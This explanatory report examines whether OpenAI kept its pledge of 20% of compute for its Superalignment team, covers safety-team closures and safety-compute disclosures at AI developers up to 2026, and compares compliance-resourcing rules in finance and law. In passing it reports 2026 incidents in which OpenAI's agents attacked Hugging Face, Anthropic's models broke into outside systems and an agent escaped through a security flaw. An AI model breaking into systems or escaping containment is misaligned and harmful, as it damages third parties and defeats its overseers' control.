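Whether a 1% to 2% share broke the pledge in its first year depends mainly on the schedule. The table again assumes that OpenAI's compute starts at 1 unit a year and quadruples annually, so a steady 1% to 2% share supplies 0.85 to 1.7 units over four years.

| Reading of the pledge | Share due in year 1 on an even schedule | What 1–2% would be in year 1 | Units due over four years | Would a steady 1–2% be enough? |
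|---|---|---|---|---|
| A fifth of all compute, as it grows | 20% | A tenth to a twentieth of the amount due | 17 | No |
| A fifth of the chips running or on order in July 2023 | 20% | A tenth to a twentieth | 2.6 | No |
| A fifth of the chips running in July 2023 | 20% | A tenth to a twentieth | 0.8 | Yes |
| A fifth of one year's supply in 2023, spread over four years | 5% | A fifth to two-fifths | 0.2 | Yes |

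If OpenAI owed the compute evenly over the four years, a 1% to 2% share broke the pledge in the first year under every reading, including the least demanding. This is true even if OpenAI's compute quadrupled smoothly from July 2023 to July 2024. Its average compute over the year would then have been about 2.2 times the starting level, and 2% of that is about 4.3% of the starting level, less than the 5% due.

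If OpenAI was free to choose the schedule, it could have supplied 1% or 2% at first and the rest by July 2027 without breaking any reading of the pledge that fixes a total for the four years. That is very close to the most extreme schedule that Kahn's source listed, with 1% or 2% for three years and the bulk in the fourth. If the pledge instead promised a fifth of all compute in every year, including compute added later, then supplying so little in the first year broke it, because extra compute in later years could not make up the shortfall.

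On Leike's definition, which includes chips on order, OpenAI could also have caught up by giving the team about 3% of its compute over the remaining three years. After a first year at 1% to 2%, it would still have had to provide about 2.6 units, out of the 84 it would have had in those three years.

However, OpenAI used the present tense in July 2023 when it wrote that it was "dedicating" the compute, and a researcher who joined the team that summer is unlikely to have thought that most of it might arrive in 2026 or 2027. The wording allowed OpenAI to schedule most of the compute for those later years, but nobody has produced evidence that it drew up such a schedule.

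### Testimony in Musk v. OpenAI

In the spring of 2026, Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman went to trial in federal court in Oakland, California. Musk, a co-founder and early funder, accused them of abandoning the company's charitable mission. Several people who knew about the team testified, but press accounts do not report any of them discussing the 20% pledge or the share of compute the team received.

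One reason is that Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers kept the case away from the subject. "This is not a trial on the safety risks of artificial intelligence", she told the lawyers, according to ABC News' *Worries about AI's risks to humanity loom over the trial* (2026). On the day Altman testified, she warned Musk's lawyers about contempt of court when they asked to raise AI safety concerns, according to Lopatto and Field's running commentary (2026).

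Rosie Campbell, who had worked on OpenAI's AGI Readiness team, came closest to the subject. She testified that the company had shifted its focus from research toward commercial products. OpenAI's lawyers asked her about the company's overall need for compute, which it met through deals with Microsoft. She agreed that commercial products required large amounts but said these were "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission", according to The Mendocino Voice (2026).

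In the same account, Campbell learned at the end of 2024 that OpenAI would dissolve both her team and the Superalignment team. This conflicts with reports from May 2024, and with OpenAI's statements at the time, that the Superalignment team had already been dissolved. The May date is much better supported, and either Campbell or the reporter may have confused the two closures.

Sutskever testified on 11 May that the Superalignment team had been doing the most important work at OpenAI "for the long term", according to WIRED's *Ilya Sutskever Stands by His Role in Sam Altman’s OpenAI Ouster*. He discussed compute only to explain why OpenAI had needed investors, saying "If there's no funding, there is no big computer".

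Kahn's sources had named Murati as one of the people deciding on the team's requests. In a video deposition reported in Harrison Dupré's *Under Threat of Perjury* (2026), she said Altman had wrongly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a model to skip an internal safety review. Murati, who reportedly told Leike to stop asking for compute, was therefore also a critic of Altman's conduct on safety, so the dispute over compute doesn't divide neatly into his allies and opponents.

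Altman testified that by 2023 it had become clear that OpenAI would need a lot more compute, both for research and for the models the public was using. This is consistent with executives facing many competing demands for chips in the team's first year, but it doesn't show how they ranked those demands.

The court did not decide whether OpenAI had neglected safety. The jury found that Musk had sued too late, according to AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026), and the judge adopted its advisory verdict and dismissed his claims, as KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* reported. Reporters may have left out a lawyer's mention of the pledge, but they would probably have covered a witness who put a number on the team's share of compute.

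### How much weight the accounts can bear

Kahn had about six sources, TechCrunch had one, and Farrow and Marantz had four for the 1% to 2% figure, plus a researcher who may have been one of the four. In total, between about six and a dozen insiders have described the shortage, depending on how many spoke to more than one outlet. Even six would be a substantial group, since the team had about 25 members when it closed, although some of the sources may have worked near the team and not on it.

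In 2024, Kahn's source mentioned 1% or 2% a year as one way OpenAI might schedule the pledge. In 2026, the same range was reported as the team's actual share. The source may already have had the actual share in mind, or discussion of the hypothetical figure may have later influenced what people remembered.

Farrow and Marantz also had documents, including Sutskever's memos and more than 200 pages of notes by Dario Amodei, who later ran Anthropic. These are unlikely to settle how much compute the team received. Amodei left OpenAI in 2020, before the team existed, and Sutskever wrote his memos for the board before the November 2023 crisis, when the team was only a few months old. Farrow and Marantz attributed the 1% to 2% figure to people, not to any document.

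The insiders had reasons to be unhappy with OpenAI, since they had lost their team and researchers often think their own project deserves more chips. Some of those named in the story now compete with the company. Sutskever and Murati founded AI companies, and Leike joined Anthropic. But former employees often hold OpenAI shares, which gives them a reason to protect its reputation. Sutskever's stake was worth about $7 billion at the time of the trial.

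OpenAI's exit agreements made it risky for former employees to criticize the company. Departing employees had to sign a promise not to disparage OpenAI or acknowledge that the promise existed, Kahn reported. If they refused to sign, they would lose shares they had already earned, and if they broke the promise, OpenAI could take those shares back. For many of them, the shares were most of their pay, according to *Miles Brundage resigned from OpenAI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, which dates the practice to 2019 or earlier. The practice became public because Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign and told the news site Vox. Altman then wrote that he had not known about the provision, that OpenAI had never used it to take anyone's shares, and that the company was changing its paperwork.

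Because of the agreements, people who talked to a reporter risked their savings, so they probably believed what they said. But those who thought the team had been treated fairly had little reason to take that risk, and those who were only mildly annoyed may have kept quiet. Kahn's sources may therefore be angrier than the team as a whole. Because they are anonymous, readers also can't check how close each one was to the budget.

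Some of these claims are better supported than others. Every insider who has spoken publicly or to a reporter described a shortage, and all of Kahn's sources said the team never got close to 20%, so both points are well supported. The 1% to 2% range comes from four people, but no document supports it. The claim about the oldest chips comes from one researcher, and the account of Murati's remark has no named source. These accounts call for the same caution Sutskever expressed in 2025, when he was questioned about allegations he had passed to the board without checking them. He said that secondhand knowledge "is an invitation for further investigation", according to the *Ilya Sutskever deposition transcript* on the forum LessWrong.

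OpenAI could settle most of this with its quarterly compute budgets from July 2023 to May 2024, the team's flex requests and the executives' replies. It could publish the team's share as a percentage without revealing the number of chips, which is what a competitor would want to know. It gave no percentage when five senators asked for one in July 2024.

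## Safety teams and safety spending at AI developers since 2024

When an AI developer closes a safety team or loses the team's leader, outsiders usually hear of it within weeks, because the people involved talk or post about it. They rarely learn how much staff time and compute the company gives to safety afterwards. Many departures and reorganisations at OpenAI have been documented since May 2024, but there is almost no public information about the resources it has given to safety in that time.

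### Departures from OpenAI in 2024

According to Daniel Kokotajlo, the researcher who had refused to sign OpenAI's exit agreement, about 30 people had worked on AGI safety at the company, and only about 16 of them remained by August 2024 (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Goldman named eight who had left after Sutskever and Leike did, including John Schulman, who had taken over the research on the risks of more powerful models only that May.

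Kokotajlo had left in April, so his count must depend partly on what former colleagues told him. In the reply Goldman quoted, OpenAI said it was proud of its safety record but gave no number. Kokotajlo counted only people who worked on future systems. Two months later, Meyer (2024) wrote in *OpenAI suffers departure of yet another AI safety expert* that around half of the company's "safety-focused staff" had left, which would be a much larger group.

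Kokotajlo described the departures as people "individually giving up", and thought OpenAI was increasingly marginalising staff who worried about AGI. But he also said that some former members of the Superalignment team had moved to other teams where they could work on similar projects. Some of those who left OpenAI, including Leike and Schulman, joined Anthropic, so the field kept their experience.

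### AGI Readiness, Mission Alignment and Preparedness

OpenAI's AGI Readiness team worked on how prepared the company and the world were for AGI. Its head, Miles Brundage, advised the executives and the board. In October 2024 he announced in *Why I’m Leaving OpenAI and What I’m Doing Next* that he was leaving and that the team would break up. The economists, until recently a sub-team, would move under OpenAI's new chief economist. The others would join various teams, and some projects would go to Mission Alignment, a team that Joshua Achiam was setting up. Brundage did not give the team's size.

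Brundage wanted more independence and more freedom to publish, and did not complain of a shortage of resources. He had already told the executives and the board a good deal about the gaps he saw. In its statement to Meyer, OpenAI praised his plans for independent research but did not explain why the team couldn't continue under someone else. The company offered him funding, compute credits and early access to its models for his new work. He had not decided whether to accept, because the help might compromise his independence.

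OpenAI disbanded its seven-person Mission Alignment team in early 2026 and moved the employees to other teams, according to Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team*. The team promoted OpenAI's stated mission of ensuring that AGI benefits all of humanity. In a statement carried by the Ukrainian site dev.ua, an OpenAI spokesperson called it a support unit that had explained the mission to staff and the public, and said the whole company now did this work. That is a reasonable description of a small communications and culture group, and closing it probably had little effect on OpenAI's technical research. But Mission Alignment had also taken over part of AGI Readiness's work, so whatever remained of those projects had to be moved for the second time in about sixteen months. Joshua Achiam, who had led Mission Alignment, became OpenAI's "chief futurist" and had left the company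 by August.

The dispute over the Preparedness team is harder to settle. The team assessed whether OpenAI's models could cause catastrophes, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. It also designed countermeasures. In July 2026 Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, put the company's safety teams under Mia Glaese, in the new position of vice president of research and safety. Johannes Heidecke, the head of safety systems, left, and Saachi Jain replaced him on an interim basis. *OpenAI folds safety into research as head of safety exits* (Stan, 2026) describes this as the second time in less than two years that OpenAI had placed its safety organisation under a research leader. Such a leader can quickly settle disputes over chips, but is also responsible for the progress of the research that competes with safety work for them.

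In August the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, a few weeks after the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. Senior staff in existing teams had taken over its work, with separate owners for biological and cyber risks. OpenAI described the change as "streamlining", according to *OpenAI reportedly disbanded its preparedness team as part of a 'streamlining' process* (Dent, 2026). The company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Dylan Scandinaro, who had come from Anthropic in February to lead the team, stayed to work on the risks of AI systems that improve themselves, according to *OpenAI scioglie il team che si occupa delle IA ribelli* (Adnkronos).

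OpenAI denied the report, and a spokesperson said, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team" (ETV Bharat, *OpenAI Denies Disbanding Its AI Risk Team*, 2026). The company had research leaders for cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and AI self-improvement, all reporting to Jain. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, pointed out that nobody disputes this arrangement. The disagreement is over whether three specialists in different teams who report to the same head of safety still form a team. None of these accounts gives the number of people involved before or after the reported disbanding.

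### Spread through the company, or easy to close

OpenAI closed Superalignment and Mission Alignment with nearly the same explanation, that the work now happened across the company. There is a decent case for spreading the work this way. Constantin found no sign that anybody lost a job in the Preparedness change. A biologist who sits with the engineers building a model's safeguards can get a weakness fixed sooner than one who writes them a report. Goldman noted that AGI safety researchers had produced some of the most effective methods for controlling existing models, which suggests that their skills are useful in product work.

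On the less favourable view, OpenAI's executives can close a safety team whenever they want, and its members keep their jobs but lose their shared budget, their leader and their authority to raise a problem that falls between subjects. Constantin's worry about Preparedness was that no single team now had the whole picture. For example, a model that is moderately good at both hacking and biology might look acceptable to each specialist.

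OpenAI and its critics are addressing different questions, so both could be right. The closures are direct evidence that the teams were unprotected, since managers were able to dissolve them, but only weak evidence about whether safety work shrank. Determining whether it did would require counting how many people still spent most of their time on the old team's subject a year later, and how much compute they used.

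Even people inside OpenAI may struggle to make that count. In April 2025, after changes in who led the company's work on catastrophic risk, an anonymous former employee told the newsletter Obsolete that details of safety procedures had been "very siloed". The former employee said they could never really tell what the company had promised, whether it had kept the promise, or who was working on it. This is only one person's account, but the problem it describes gets worse when the work has no team of its own.

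Outsiders occasionally learn how much time developers spend on safety testing. Sources told Fortune that OpenAI had given staff nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o, which it released in 2024, and the Financial Times reported in April 2025 that the company had cut safety testing from months to days. OpenAI responded by referring the publication Obsolete to its updated framework for managing catastrophic risks.

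### What developers disclose

Anthropic reported that 6% of its research compute went to safety in one week of July 2026, which seems to be the only such share that any large developer has published. Journalists interpreted a second figure in Anthropic's post, 12%, differently. EconoTimes took it to be the share of research compute used by AI-driven research. The Israeli newspaper Globes, in *אנתרופיק מציגה*, took it to be the share of AI-led research that went to safety. Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, reported that 6% to 12% went to safety monitoring, depending on the type of research, which fits the Globes interpretation.

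If Globes and Ghaffary are right, safety took a larger share of research compute where Anthropic's model Claude did more of the work, and a smaller share elsewhere. If AI-led research used a quarter of that compute, for example, safety's share of the rest would be about 4%. Some of the safety compute may also have gone to what Ghaffary calls "monitoring". Anthropic had more than 30,000 AI agents doing research and engineering at any one time in August, and running software to watch them differs from running experiments on how to align a future system. If monitoring took most of the 6%, little was left for the kind of research the Superalignment team did.

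Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute in the first half of 2026, about three-quarters of it on uses other than serving paying customers. If that three-quarters all went to AI research and the July week was typical, safety compute cost roughly $400 million over the six months, or a little over 4% of total compute spending. That is well above the 1% to 2% that insiders reported for the Superalignment team. But Anthropic counted safety work across the company, while the OpenAI estimate covers one team, so the figures don't show which company devoted a larger share of its compute to safety.

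The other developers have published less. OpenAI has given a figure for the extra compute that its monitoring needs, but no total for safety. Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI (now SpaceXAI) do not appear to have published the share of resources they devote to safety, and none of the five seems to have published a safety budget in dollars.

| Developer | Compute for safety | Staff working on safety |
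|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | No total published; insiders estimated 1–2% for the Superalignment team in 2023–24 | No total published; Kokotajlo counted about 16 people in AGI safety in August 2024 |
| Anthropic | Company estimate of about 6% of AI research compute, 13–20 July 2026 | No figure known |
| Google DeepMind | No figure known | No figure known |
| Meta | No figure known | No figure known |
| xAI | No figure known | No figure known |

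Independent estimates do not show how much compute goes to safety either. Epoch AI estimates how much compute each of these five companies uses, including rented chips, and divides it between research and running models. It has no separate category for safety. Alignment experiments would count as research, and monitoring a model while customers use it would probably count as running models, so even exact figures would not show safety's share.

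To get better data, Romeo Dean and Thomas Larsen propose in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (2026) that each company record the chip-hours, chip type, user and model for every job it runs. The company would then sort the jobs into work that makes models more capable and everything else, and publish the split. They think that with additional auditing the error could stay at around 6%, even if companies tried to cheat. That would be accurate enough to detect a large shift away from capability research, but it might not be accurate enough to measure safety work, because the error could be as large as the whole share that Anthropic reported.

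Companies also have reasons to hide the details. Anthropic shared internal data with METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, and let it interview researchers for a study of how fast Anthropic's development was accelerating. METR concluded that development was moving about twice as fast as a year earlier. Anthropic then removed a lot of material from the public version, and its co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this made METR's work harder to check, according to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He argued that the missing material was commercially sensitive and could help others go faster.

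Anthropic plans to give outside evaluators offices, badges and company laptops, and Altman said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Evaluators with that access could see a team's requests for chips and the answers it got, which published percentages of compute don't show.

### Resources that move after an incident

Developers moved resources quickly under the pressure of the 2026 incidents. In August OpenAI announced that it had paused some training for two weeks after the Hugging Face attack and was introducing new security protocols (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*). It also postponed its public share offering, expected that year, while its safety work continued. In September, after further incidents, it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models. Anthropic, whose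 models had also broken into outside systems, moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work in August.

These decisions were expensive, and they count against the view that developers will never give up product work for safety. A company that can stop training its best models for two weeks could have found more chips for a team of 25 in 2023, but its executives refused because they ranked other projects higher. By the time of the 2026 decisions, another company had already been harmed and reporters were asking about it.

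A pause doesn't automatically give safety researchers more compute, because the company can use the chips freed from a training run to serve customers or for other research. Stopping evaluations can even reduce safety work, since some evaluations exist to find dangerous behaviour. An outsider would need to know how the company allocated compute before, during and after the pause to tell whether safety work gained any.

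Anthropic's transfer added people, but only to particular kinds of work. Security engineers can fix the security flaw that let an agent escape, and product engineers can learn to help them fairly quickly. Alignment research on systems that don't exist yet requires specialists and long experiments, and an incident does little to raise its priority unless somebody traces the cause to an alignment problem.

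The main difference between such a surge and a protected budget is who can end it. The executives who moved 150 engineers in August can move them back when the press loses interest or a rival releases a better product, and the teams that lent the engineers will ask for them back. If the engineers stayed for three months, they would do about as much work as a permanent team of 37 or 38 people does in a year. The permanent team would have been in place in June, before the attack on Hugging Face, and with a protected budget it would still be there the following spring.

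A company can't keep 150 spare engineers waiting for an emergency, and a fixed budget may pay for the wrong skills when one comes, so a developer probably needs both a fixed safety budget and surges. But a company that waits for an incident spends late, whereas in Gan's model, at the baseline settings, safety compute taken from customers' share comes earlier in the period than customers' own use.

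One proposal would tie safety spending to model capability, so that it doesn't depend on an accident happening first. In a LessWrong post, *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, ptd (2026) asks developers to commit a quarter of their compute to safety by the time models score 205 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, with the share rising after that. GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's strongest public model at the time, scored 169. ptd admits that the numbers are rough. Such a commitment would give safety teams a target to plan for, but executives could still break it, as critics say OpenAI's did with its 20% pledge.

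## Rules that require adequate resources for compliance and risk staff

Regulators that require companies to fund compliance and risk staff seldom set a fixed share like OpenAI's 20% compute pledge. They require "sufficient" or "necessary" resources and leave each company to decide how much that is. The main rules come from finance and criminal law. None of them bound OpenAI's research budget, because OpenAI is not a bank or an investment firm and the Superalignment team did not monitor legal compliance. But regulators and prosecutors have had to work out how to tell when a company is underfunding a unit that its managers would rather not fund, and several of the questions they ask apply almost unchanged to OpenAI's team.

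### What counts as a resource

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of bank supervisors from the main financial centres, writes standards that have no legal force of their own but that its members apply in their countries. In *Compliance and the compliance function in banks* (2005), the committee said that a bank's compliance function should have "the resources to carry out its responsibilities effectively". It explained this principle in one paragraph, which is mostly about the qualifications, experience, sound understanding of the rules and regular training that compliance staff need. The paragraph does not mention money or computers, but its general requirement for "sufficient and appropriate" resources is broad enough to cover both.

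Ten years later, the Basel Committee's *Corporate governance principles for banks* (2015) set a similar standard for a bank's risk unit. The unit should have "sufficient stature, independence, resources and access to the board", according to a summary of the same name by the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which hosts the committee. Resources are only one of these four conditions, and even a well-staffed risk unit can't limit a bank's risks if nobody listens to it. The committee still lists both papers as current.

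In the European Union, the duty is binding law. Article 22 of the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/565* (2016) requires the compliance function of investment firms, such as brokers, to have the "necessary authority, resources, expertise and access to all relevant information". A small firm with simple business can be exempt from some of the article's other conditions, such as the ban on compliance staff taking part in the activities they monitor, but not from the one on resources. Better Regulation's *Article 22 Compliance* shows no change to the EU article since 3 January 2018. The United Kingdom kept a copy after leaving the EU and revoked the last of it in October 2025, after its financial regulator proposed moving the duties into the regulator's own rulebook.

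The EU's Digital Markets Act imposes a similar duty on the very large online platforms that the EU designates as gatekeepers. They must have a compliance function with "sufficient authority, stature and resources", according to the text reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 5*. That function checks whether the platform obeys the act, so the duty would not cover alignment researchers, even at a designated company.

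The EU's securities regulator, the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), gives the most detailed official account of adequate resources. Its *Guidelines on certain aspects of the MiFID II compliance function requirements* (2020) explains how firms should apply Article 22. MiFID II is the EU's main law on investment services. Under the guidelines, the right number of compliance staff depends on the kind and scale of a firm's business. When a firm significantly expands a business unit, it should expand compliance as far as the change in risk requires. Senior managers should check at least once a year whether they still have enough compliance staff with the right expertise. Compliance also needs sufficient computer systems and access to the firm's databases, recorded phone calls and audit reports.

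ESMA went further on budgets, saying that if a firm sets them by department, the compliance budget should be "consistent with the level of compliance risk the firm is exposed to". The firm should consult the compliance officer before it sets that budget, and should document any significant cut with a detailed explanation.

These steps slow a cut but do not prevent it. A chief executive who has to explain in writing why he is halving the compliance budget may reconsider, and if he goes ahead, a regulator can ask to see the explanation. But he only has to consult the compliance officer, who has no veto. ESMA did not say who must receive the explanation or approve the cut.

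In December 2025 ESMA finished another set of guidelines on internal controls, which took effect on 1 October 2026. They apply to credit rating agencies, benchmark administrators and firms that handle market data, and they replace older guidelines for rating agencies, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *ESMA final report on guidelines on internal controls for benchmark administrators*. The 2020 guidelines for investment firms stay in place.

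Federal judges consult the U.S. Sentencing Guidelines when they sentence a company. Under section 8B2.1, a compliance program counts as effective only if the people who run it from day to day have adequate resources, appropriate authority and direct access to the board or one of its committees. The section does not define adequate resources, but under its commentary a large company should devote more to compliance than a small one.

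The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Amendments to the Sentencing Guidelines* (2026) will take effect on 1 November 2026 unless Congress intervenes. Resch (2026), in *U.S. Sentencing Commission*, lists the subjects of the seven amendments, which include drug offences, inflation adjustments and sentences for multiple counts but not compliance programs. The requirement that these programs have adequate resources therefore appears unchanged.

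The *Evaluation of Corporate Compliance Programs*, which the U.S. Justice Department's criminal division revised in September 2024, lists questions for prosecutors to use when judging a company's compliance program. Prosecutors ask whether compliance has enough staff and money to audit the business, analyse the results and act on them. They also ask whether the company has ever refused its compliance staff's requests for resources, and on what grounds.

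Since the 2024 revision, prosecutors also ask whether there is an imbalance between the technology and resources a company uses to find and win business and those it uses to detect and reduce risks. Suppose a drug maker uses AI to choose which doctors its sales staff should visit, while two compliance officers check its payments to those doctors on a spreadsheet. Because the company bought good software for sales, it would struggle to convince a prosecutor that it could not afford better resources for compliance.

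### Who judges, and what a shortfall costs

Companies first decide for themselves what resources they need. ESMA let firms decide which "level of resources" suits them, and the Basel Committee let individual banks decide how best to apply its principles. Someone else then reviews the decision, but the timing of the review and the reviewer's powers vary considerably.

| Text | Who reviews the company's judgement | What can follow from a shortfall |
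|---|---|---|
| Basel Committee papers | The bank's board and internal auditors, then its national supervisor | The supervisor presses for changes; any penalty depends on national law |
| Article 22 | The national financial regulator | The firm has broken the law; the regulator can refuse to authorise a new firm and can penalise an existing one |
| ESMA guidelines | The same regulator | The regulator can require changes within a reasonable time, but any penalty has to rest on the law behind the guidelines |
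| Sentencing Guidelines, section 8B2.1 | A federal judge, after a conviction | The company can lose a reduction in its fine |
| Justice Department evaluation | A prosecutor, during an investigation | The company risks charges, a harsher settlement, a larger fine or an outside monitor |

Under the Sentencing Guidelines, a judge multiplies a base fine, which reflects the seriousness of the offence and the money involved, according to a score for the company's culpability. With the usual starting score of five points, the fine is one to two times the base. An effective compliance program takes off three points, which lowers the multipliers to 0.4–0.8. On a base fine of $10 million, the range falls from $10–20 million to $4–8 million. A company whose compliance staff lacked adequate resources may not get the three points.

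American judges and prosecutors examine a company's compliance program only once they suspect or have proved a crime. The prospect of a smaller fine gives companies a reason to fund compliance beforehand, but nobody checks whether they have. In Europe, a national regulator should assess whether a new investment firm's compliance function has adequate resources before authorising the firm, and it should keep checking afterwards, with more attention to riskier firms.

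Even so, a European firm does not have to report whether it follows ESMA's guidelines, and it can often change its compliance staffing without its regulator's approval. The guidelines also depend on the national regulators who apply them. Ireland's central bank told ESMA that it already complied with some of the guidelines and would build the rest into its supervision, while the Bank of Greece said it intended to comply after completing the necessary legal steps. ESMA reviewed the national regulators' supervision of compliance functions in 2017 and found problems. Its *Follow up report to the compliance function peer review* (2023) examined how the regulators had responded.

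### Why the texts set no percentage

The main reason to require adequate resources rather than a fixed share of staff is that companies of the same size can need very different amounts of checking. ESMA's list of relevant factors includes the types of products and clients, sales through agents and cross-border business. For example, two firms might each have 200 employees. One sells three simple funds to pension schemes in a single country, and the other sells complex derivatives to private customers through 300 agents in twelve countries. A rule that 3% of staff must work in compliance would give each firm six compliance officers. The first firm might not have enough work for them, while each officer at the second would have 50 agents to supervise.

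A compliance budget set as a percentage of revenue also rises and falls with revenue. If a broker spends 5% of its revenue on compliance and revenue falls from €40 million to €24 million, the compliance budget falls from €2 million to €1.2 million. The broker may still have the same customers, and sales staff who are missing their targets have more reason to mislead those customers. When revenue grows quickly, the compliance office can receive more money than it can use well.

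Regulators also have a legal reason to avoid a fixed quota. If the rule required firms to spend 5%, a firm could spend it on badly trained staff and argue that it had complied. It could not make that argument under a rule requiring enough resources to do the work. JD Supra's *ESMA's new guidelines on the MiFID II* describes a general shift among regulators from detailed prescription towards judging firms by principles and outcomes, and a fixed quota would go against that shift.

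This flexibility makes it hard for outsiders to tell when a firm falls short. To decide whether eight compliance officers are enough, an inspector has to know what the firm sells, how often things go wrong and how good the eight are. The firm knows all this better than the inspector and can usually make a plausible case for the number it already employs. An inspector can check a spending quota from just the amount spent and the total, before any harm has occurred.

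A quota can also help the head of the unit defend her budget inside the company. Under an adequacy rule, she has to show every year what her staff would do with more money, while competing with colleagues who can show expected sales. If the company has promised her a fixed share, she only has to point to the promise.

Managers can meet a quota without helping the unit, by counting other work towards it or supplying something cheap. A company that promises its safety team 10% of its chips and hands over the slowest 10% has technically kept its promise. A legal minimum can also become the normal amount, because managers who have met it can refuse to provide more. To prevent evasion, a regulator would have to define what counts as spending, how to measure it and how often, which would make the rule less simple.

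Whether a quota makes sense therefore depends on how well anyone can measure the need. A compliance office can work out its staffing from its caseload, so a quota would replace good information with a cruder number. Alignment researchers have no comparable measure, so the usual objection that a percentage ignores need is weaker, and it matters more that a quota is easy to check.

The objection about quality is stronger, because old or scattered chips are of little use for large alignment experiments. If the developer specified the type of chip and the schedule, a share of compute would suit alignment researchers better than a share of staff would suit a bank's compliance office. OpenAI's pledge specified neither. A percentage should be simple to check, but OpenAI did not publish the team's allocation or its total compute, so outsiders could not tell whether the team received the promised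 share.

### The tests applied to OpenAI's team

ESMA's guidelines and the Justice Department's questions can still be used to assess the conduct that insiders reported at OpenAI. This comparison treats the Superalignment team as a compliance office, which it was not, and relies on accounts that OpenAI has neither confirmed nor answered with figures.

ESMA's first test is whether the budget matches the risk. OpenAI put the risk as high as human extinction, and its only published estimate of the resources the problem deserved was the 20% it pledged. By that standard, the 1% to 2% of compute that four insiders reported looks far too low. But Leike did not know how much compute the work would need, and a small early budget could have been reasonable while no method was ready to run at scale. The best evidence against that reading is the source who told Kahn that the shortage held back the team's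 more ambitious ideas, which, if true, means the team already had experiments it could not run.

The next test is whether the company consulted the head of the unit before setting the budget. Leike and Sutskever wrote the announcement of the pledge, and executives then heard and refused many of the team's requests. No public account describes whether anyone consulted Leike or Sutskever before fixing each quarter's allocation. Murati reportedly told Leike to stop pressing because the commitment had never been realistic, which suggests that the executives had at least heard his case. OpenAI might well pass this test, because a firm can meet it by consulting an officer and then ignoring his advice.

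Whether the rule on significant cuts would have applied to OpenAI depends on whether the pledge counts as a budget. If it does, a team that received 2% instead of 20% lost nine-tenths of its promised compute, and OpenAI should have explained this in writing. But Kahn's sources said that OpenAI never set the promised compute aside. On a strict reading, the rule covers only cuts to an existing budget, so OpenAI would not have had to explain the gap.

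A refused flex request is not a cut either, because it leaves the existing allocation unchanged. Only a fall from one quarter to the next would clearly count. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage worsened after the crisis of November 2023, which may mean the allocation fell, but they gave no quarterly figures. If the team's budget did fall, nobody has reported a written explanation. ESMA's rule therefore works best for a unit that once had enough resources, and does little for one that was short of them from the beginning.

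ESMA would have expected the team's resources to grow with the risk. OpenAI's capacity roughly tripled between 2023 and 2024, so if the team's share stayed constant at 1% to 2%, its number of chips would also have roughly tripled. The insiders gave a single range for the whole period, so the team's share may have fallen within that range while its chip count rose.

Staff numbers were probably not the main problem, since the team grew slightly and closed before a yearly review would have been due. ESMA's separate requirement for sufficient computer systems is the closest to a compute requirement, and insiders' accounts of a shortage and old chips are most damaging on this point.

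OpenAI later argued that the pledge covered safety work across the company. ESMA lets a firm combine compliance with another control function, but the firm must then ensure "enough resources for MiFID-compliance at all times". By analogy, OpenAI could count other teams' work toward the pledge, but it would still have to show that superintelligence alignment got enough compute, and compute spent on content moderation could not make up for a shortage.

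The Justice Department's question about refused requests fits the OpenAI case most closely. A prosecutor would ask why executives turned down so many flex requests. They may have had good reasons, because other teams were also short of chips and some of the proposed experiments may have been weak. The closest thing to a reason in the public accounts is Murati's reported remark, but it concerns whether OpenAI could ever have kept its promise, not why a particular experiment was refused chips. A company that had recorded a reason for each refusal could answer the question quickly.

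At first sight, the Superalignment team had far less compute than the rest of OpenAI's research. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and development in 2024. If the team's share, 1% to 2% of all compute, was worth $68 million to $136 million a year, OpenAI spent roughly $36 to $73 on other research compute for every dollar of the team's.

A prosecutor could not rely on that ratio alone, because the other research included the alignment of current models, and chips used for that should count toward safety. A large imbalance is also normal, since even a careful bank spends far more on its business than on compliance. The Justice Department has set no acceptable ratio. The useful evidence would be a pattern, such as safety teams regularly getting old hardware while product teams got new chips, and any reasons the executives gave for it.

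A company under criminal investigation has a strong reason to produce its budgets, its teams' requests for resources and the replies, because it wants credit for its compliance program and prosecutors can subpoena what it withholds. The senators who questioned OpenAI in 2024 only sent a letter, which the company could answer without giving the percentage of compute devoted to safety.

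## Rules that keep a safety budget out of management's hands

Under an adequacy rule, a company's managers decide how much a control function gets, and someone else reviews the decision later, sometimes only after a crime. Lawmakers, accident investigators and a professional body have also drawn up arrangements that take part of the decision away from managers in advance. Five of these come from accounting, derivatives trading, spaceflight and nuclear power. None covered OpenAI's Superalignment team, but each could be adapted to compute. They differ in who decides the amount, who pays and what happens when a manager refuses.

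### Directors decide what the auditors cost

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at the energy company Enron and the telecoms company WorldCom. Section 301 concerns the audit committee, the directors who oversee a listed company's accounts and the outside accountants who check them. As worded in the U.S. Code, it requires the company to provide "appropriate funding, as determined by the audit committee", to pay those accountants and any lawyers or other advisers the committee hires.

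The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, wrote the detailed rule in 2003. It reasoned that if managers controlled the fees, the committee and its advisers could be less willing to raise disagreements with the managers. The SEC asked the public whether to limit what a committee could spend. Nearly everyone who answered opposed a limit, arguing that the rest of the board and the directors' legal duties to the company would prevent abuse, and the SEC set none. It also followed some commenters' advice and made companies pay the committee's administrative expenses, which the act had left out.

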